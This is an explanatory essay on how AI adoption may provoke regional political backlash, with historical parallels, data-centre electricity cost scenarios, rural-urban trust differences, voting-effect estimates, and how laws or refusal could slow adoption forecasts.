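*More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, compares places in early twentieth-century Sweden, where power lines spread from hydroelectric plants regardless of earlier local conditions, so that some places got electricity before others. Strikes became more common after electricity arrived, but almost none were about the new machines. Electricity had increased the demand for labour, and workers used their stronger position to ask for higher pay.

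Threshing machines, robots and electricity in Sweden all led to conflict in the places that adopted them. Regions that adopt a technology late should therefore see such conflict late, or avoid it if the technology never becomes common there. Computers replaced clerks first in expensive cities, so anger over jobs lost to AI may also begin in cities rather than in the rural counties that use AI least.

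The political reaction may also depend on whether people in a region identify with the lost work. Kim and Pelc (2026) argue in *Geography of Grievance* that industries concentrated in one region become part of its identity, which makes their decline more political. They use this to explain why some economic shocks transform elections while voters accept others as ordinary change.

The American workers who are most exposed to AI and least able to find other work are mostly clerical staff. These workers make up less than 7 per cent of employment in every metropolitan area, so few places depend on their jobs the way a steel town depends on its mill. Clerical job losses may therefore cause less regional anger than factory closures did, even if they affect as many people. A town where call centres are the main employer would be an exception.

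### Data centres and electricity bills

People can object to a data centre whether or not they use AI, so opposition can come from places that lead in AI use. A data centre takes up land and needs a lot of electricity, while its computers serve users all over the country. The host county may gain tax revenue and building work, but most of the equipment comes from elsewhere. Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and ranks fourth among American states in Microsoft's estimates of AI use.

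Whether a data centre raises local electricity bills depends on how much of the extra cost it pays. Suppose a power company serves 100,000 households, and its plants and lines cost $100 million a year, or $1,000 per household. A new data centre requires another $60 million a year of plants and lines.

| What happens | Data centre pays | Households pay | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | – | $100 million | $1,000 |
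| It pays half of its extra cost | $30 million | $130 million | $1,300 |
| It pays all of its extra cost | $60 million | $100 million | $1,000 |
| It also pays towards existing lines | $80 million | $80 million | $800 |
| It closes after the company has built for it | $0 | $160 million | $1,600 |

A large new customer such as a data centre can make electricity cheaper for everyone, as additional farms did on a rural power line, or it can leave households paying for plants that nobody needs. State regulators usually decide how to divide the costs. Residents have to judge a proposal before they know how long the data centre will stay. Bills can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as fuel prices, so a household may blame a data centre for an increase it did not cause.

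Joslyn, who writes about Kansas, expects fierce political battles over data-centre expansion, AI regulation and lost jobs. To test whether data centres change votes, researchers could compare votes before and after construction in areas near new data centres and in similar areas further away. The comparison would have to account for developers choosing places where they expect little opposition, which would make data centres look more popular than they are.

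### Trust in AI in cities and in the countryside

Rural Americans trust AI less than urban Americans do. Axios reports a survey in which fewer than four in ten rural people thought AI would probably serve the public interest, while a majority of city residents thought so.

People might use AI less because they distrust it, or distrust it because they have little experience with it. Rural areas also have fewer young adults and office jobs, which could lower both trust and use. A single survey can't separate these explanations. A company that believes distrust comes from inexperience might expect opposition to disappear as more people try its product.

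Young people are a reason to doubt that wider use of AI reduces opposition to it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Axios that people of college age are the heaviest users of AI and among its loudest critics. A student may use AI for coursework while worrying about finding a job. Smith also acknowledged that AI companies have not made their products useful enough to rural people, and said that a bad image usually reflects a real failing.

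AI use also varies widely between cities. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, it ranges from almost 40 per cent in Washington to just over 25 per cent in Pittsburgh. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between metropolitan and rural counties in Microsoft's estimates, so a political divide over AI might not follow the urban-rural boundary.

### Has low AI use caused a backlash?

No study has yet shown that low AI use caused a political backlash. Joslyn comes closest to predicting one. He points out that the cities and college towns with high AI use lean Democratic, while rural counties with low use lean Republican, and he expects AI to deepen the divide.

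Those counties leaned the same way before ChatGPT existed, so the pattern doesn't show that AI affected anyone's vote. Joslyn expects people who are skilled with AI, and have the money to use it well, to dominate decisions about AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

The European estimates suggest that missing out on AI's gains would have only a small effect on voting. Suppose AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, the top of the OECD's 2024 range, and a region gets only half of this because half as many people use AI there. Its growth would then be 0.3 points a year slower. After 14 years, Dijkstra and colleagues' main estimate implies about 0.6 points more of the vote for anti-establishment parties, and their other two estimates imply about 0.2 points. For a region that got none of the gains, the main estimate implies 1.3 points.

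An effect of this size could change a very close election, but researchers would struggle to detect it among everything else that affects votes. It would also take years to appear. Rural counties may be only about two years behind metropolitan ones in AI use, whereas the European studies measured decline over more than a decade.

Missing out on AI could matter more if it prevents a region from recovering from an earlier decline. Voters who already feel neglected may see AI as further evidence that their region is being left behind, even if it has barely affected their incomes. The German survey suggests that such feelings matter more than measured deprivation. For now, there is better evidence that losing jobs would cause a backlash than that missing out on AI would.

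### How a backlash could slow adoption

A local ban on data centres does little to reduce AI use in the place that passes it. Residents can still use AI services hosted in another state, and the developer can build there instead. Bans would slow adoption only if enough places passed them to make computing scarce or more expensive. That would affect every region, including those that welcomed data centres.

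State and national laws can have a much larger effect on forecasts. A national rule requiring human approval of AI decisions in hospitals or banks, for example, would apply in San Francisco as well as in rural Kansas. The delay might be worthwhile if the rule prevented harm, but a productivity forecast would still need to account for it.

The example from the forecasts, in which adoption has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches 53 per cent in year 10, shows how much a national delay could matter:

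| What slows adoption | National adoption in year 10 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | – |
| Areas with 14% of output start five years late | 49% | 8% |
| Laws delay the whole country by one year | 49% | 7% |
| Laws delay the whole country by two years | 44% | 17% |

A one-year delay everywhere lowers the forecast about as much as a five-year delay in all areas outside cities. If a regional backlash leads to national laws that delay adoption, it could therefore affect productivity much more than the region's own slow adoption does. This effect would still fade as adoption approached its ceiling, unless the laws permanently ruled out some uses.

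People can also refuse to use AI when no law restricts it. A patient may insist on a human doctor, or a union may negotiate limits on automation. An employer may go without a tool to avoid an argument with staff, just as an English farmer in 1830 might have gone without a threshing machine for fear of arson.

People are most likely to keep refusing to use AI where they distrust it and their work gives them little reason to change their minds. Their refusal would lower the maximum level of adoption in those places, which could still lose work to firms elsewhere that use AI.
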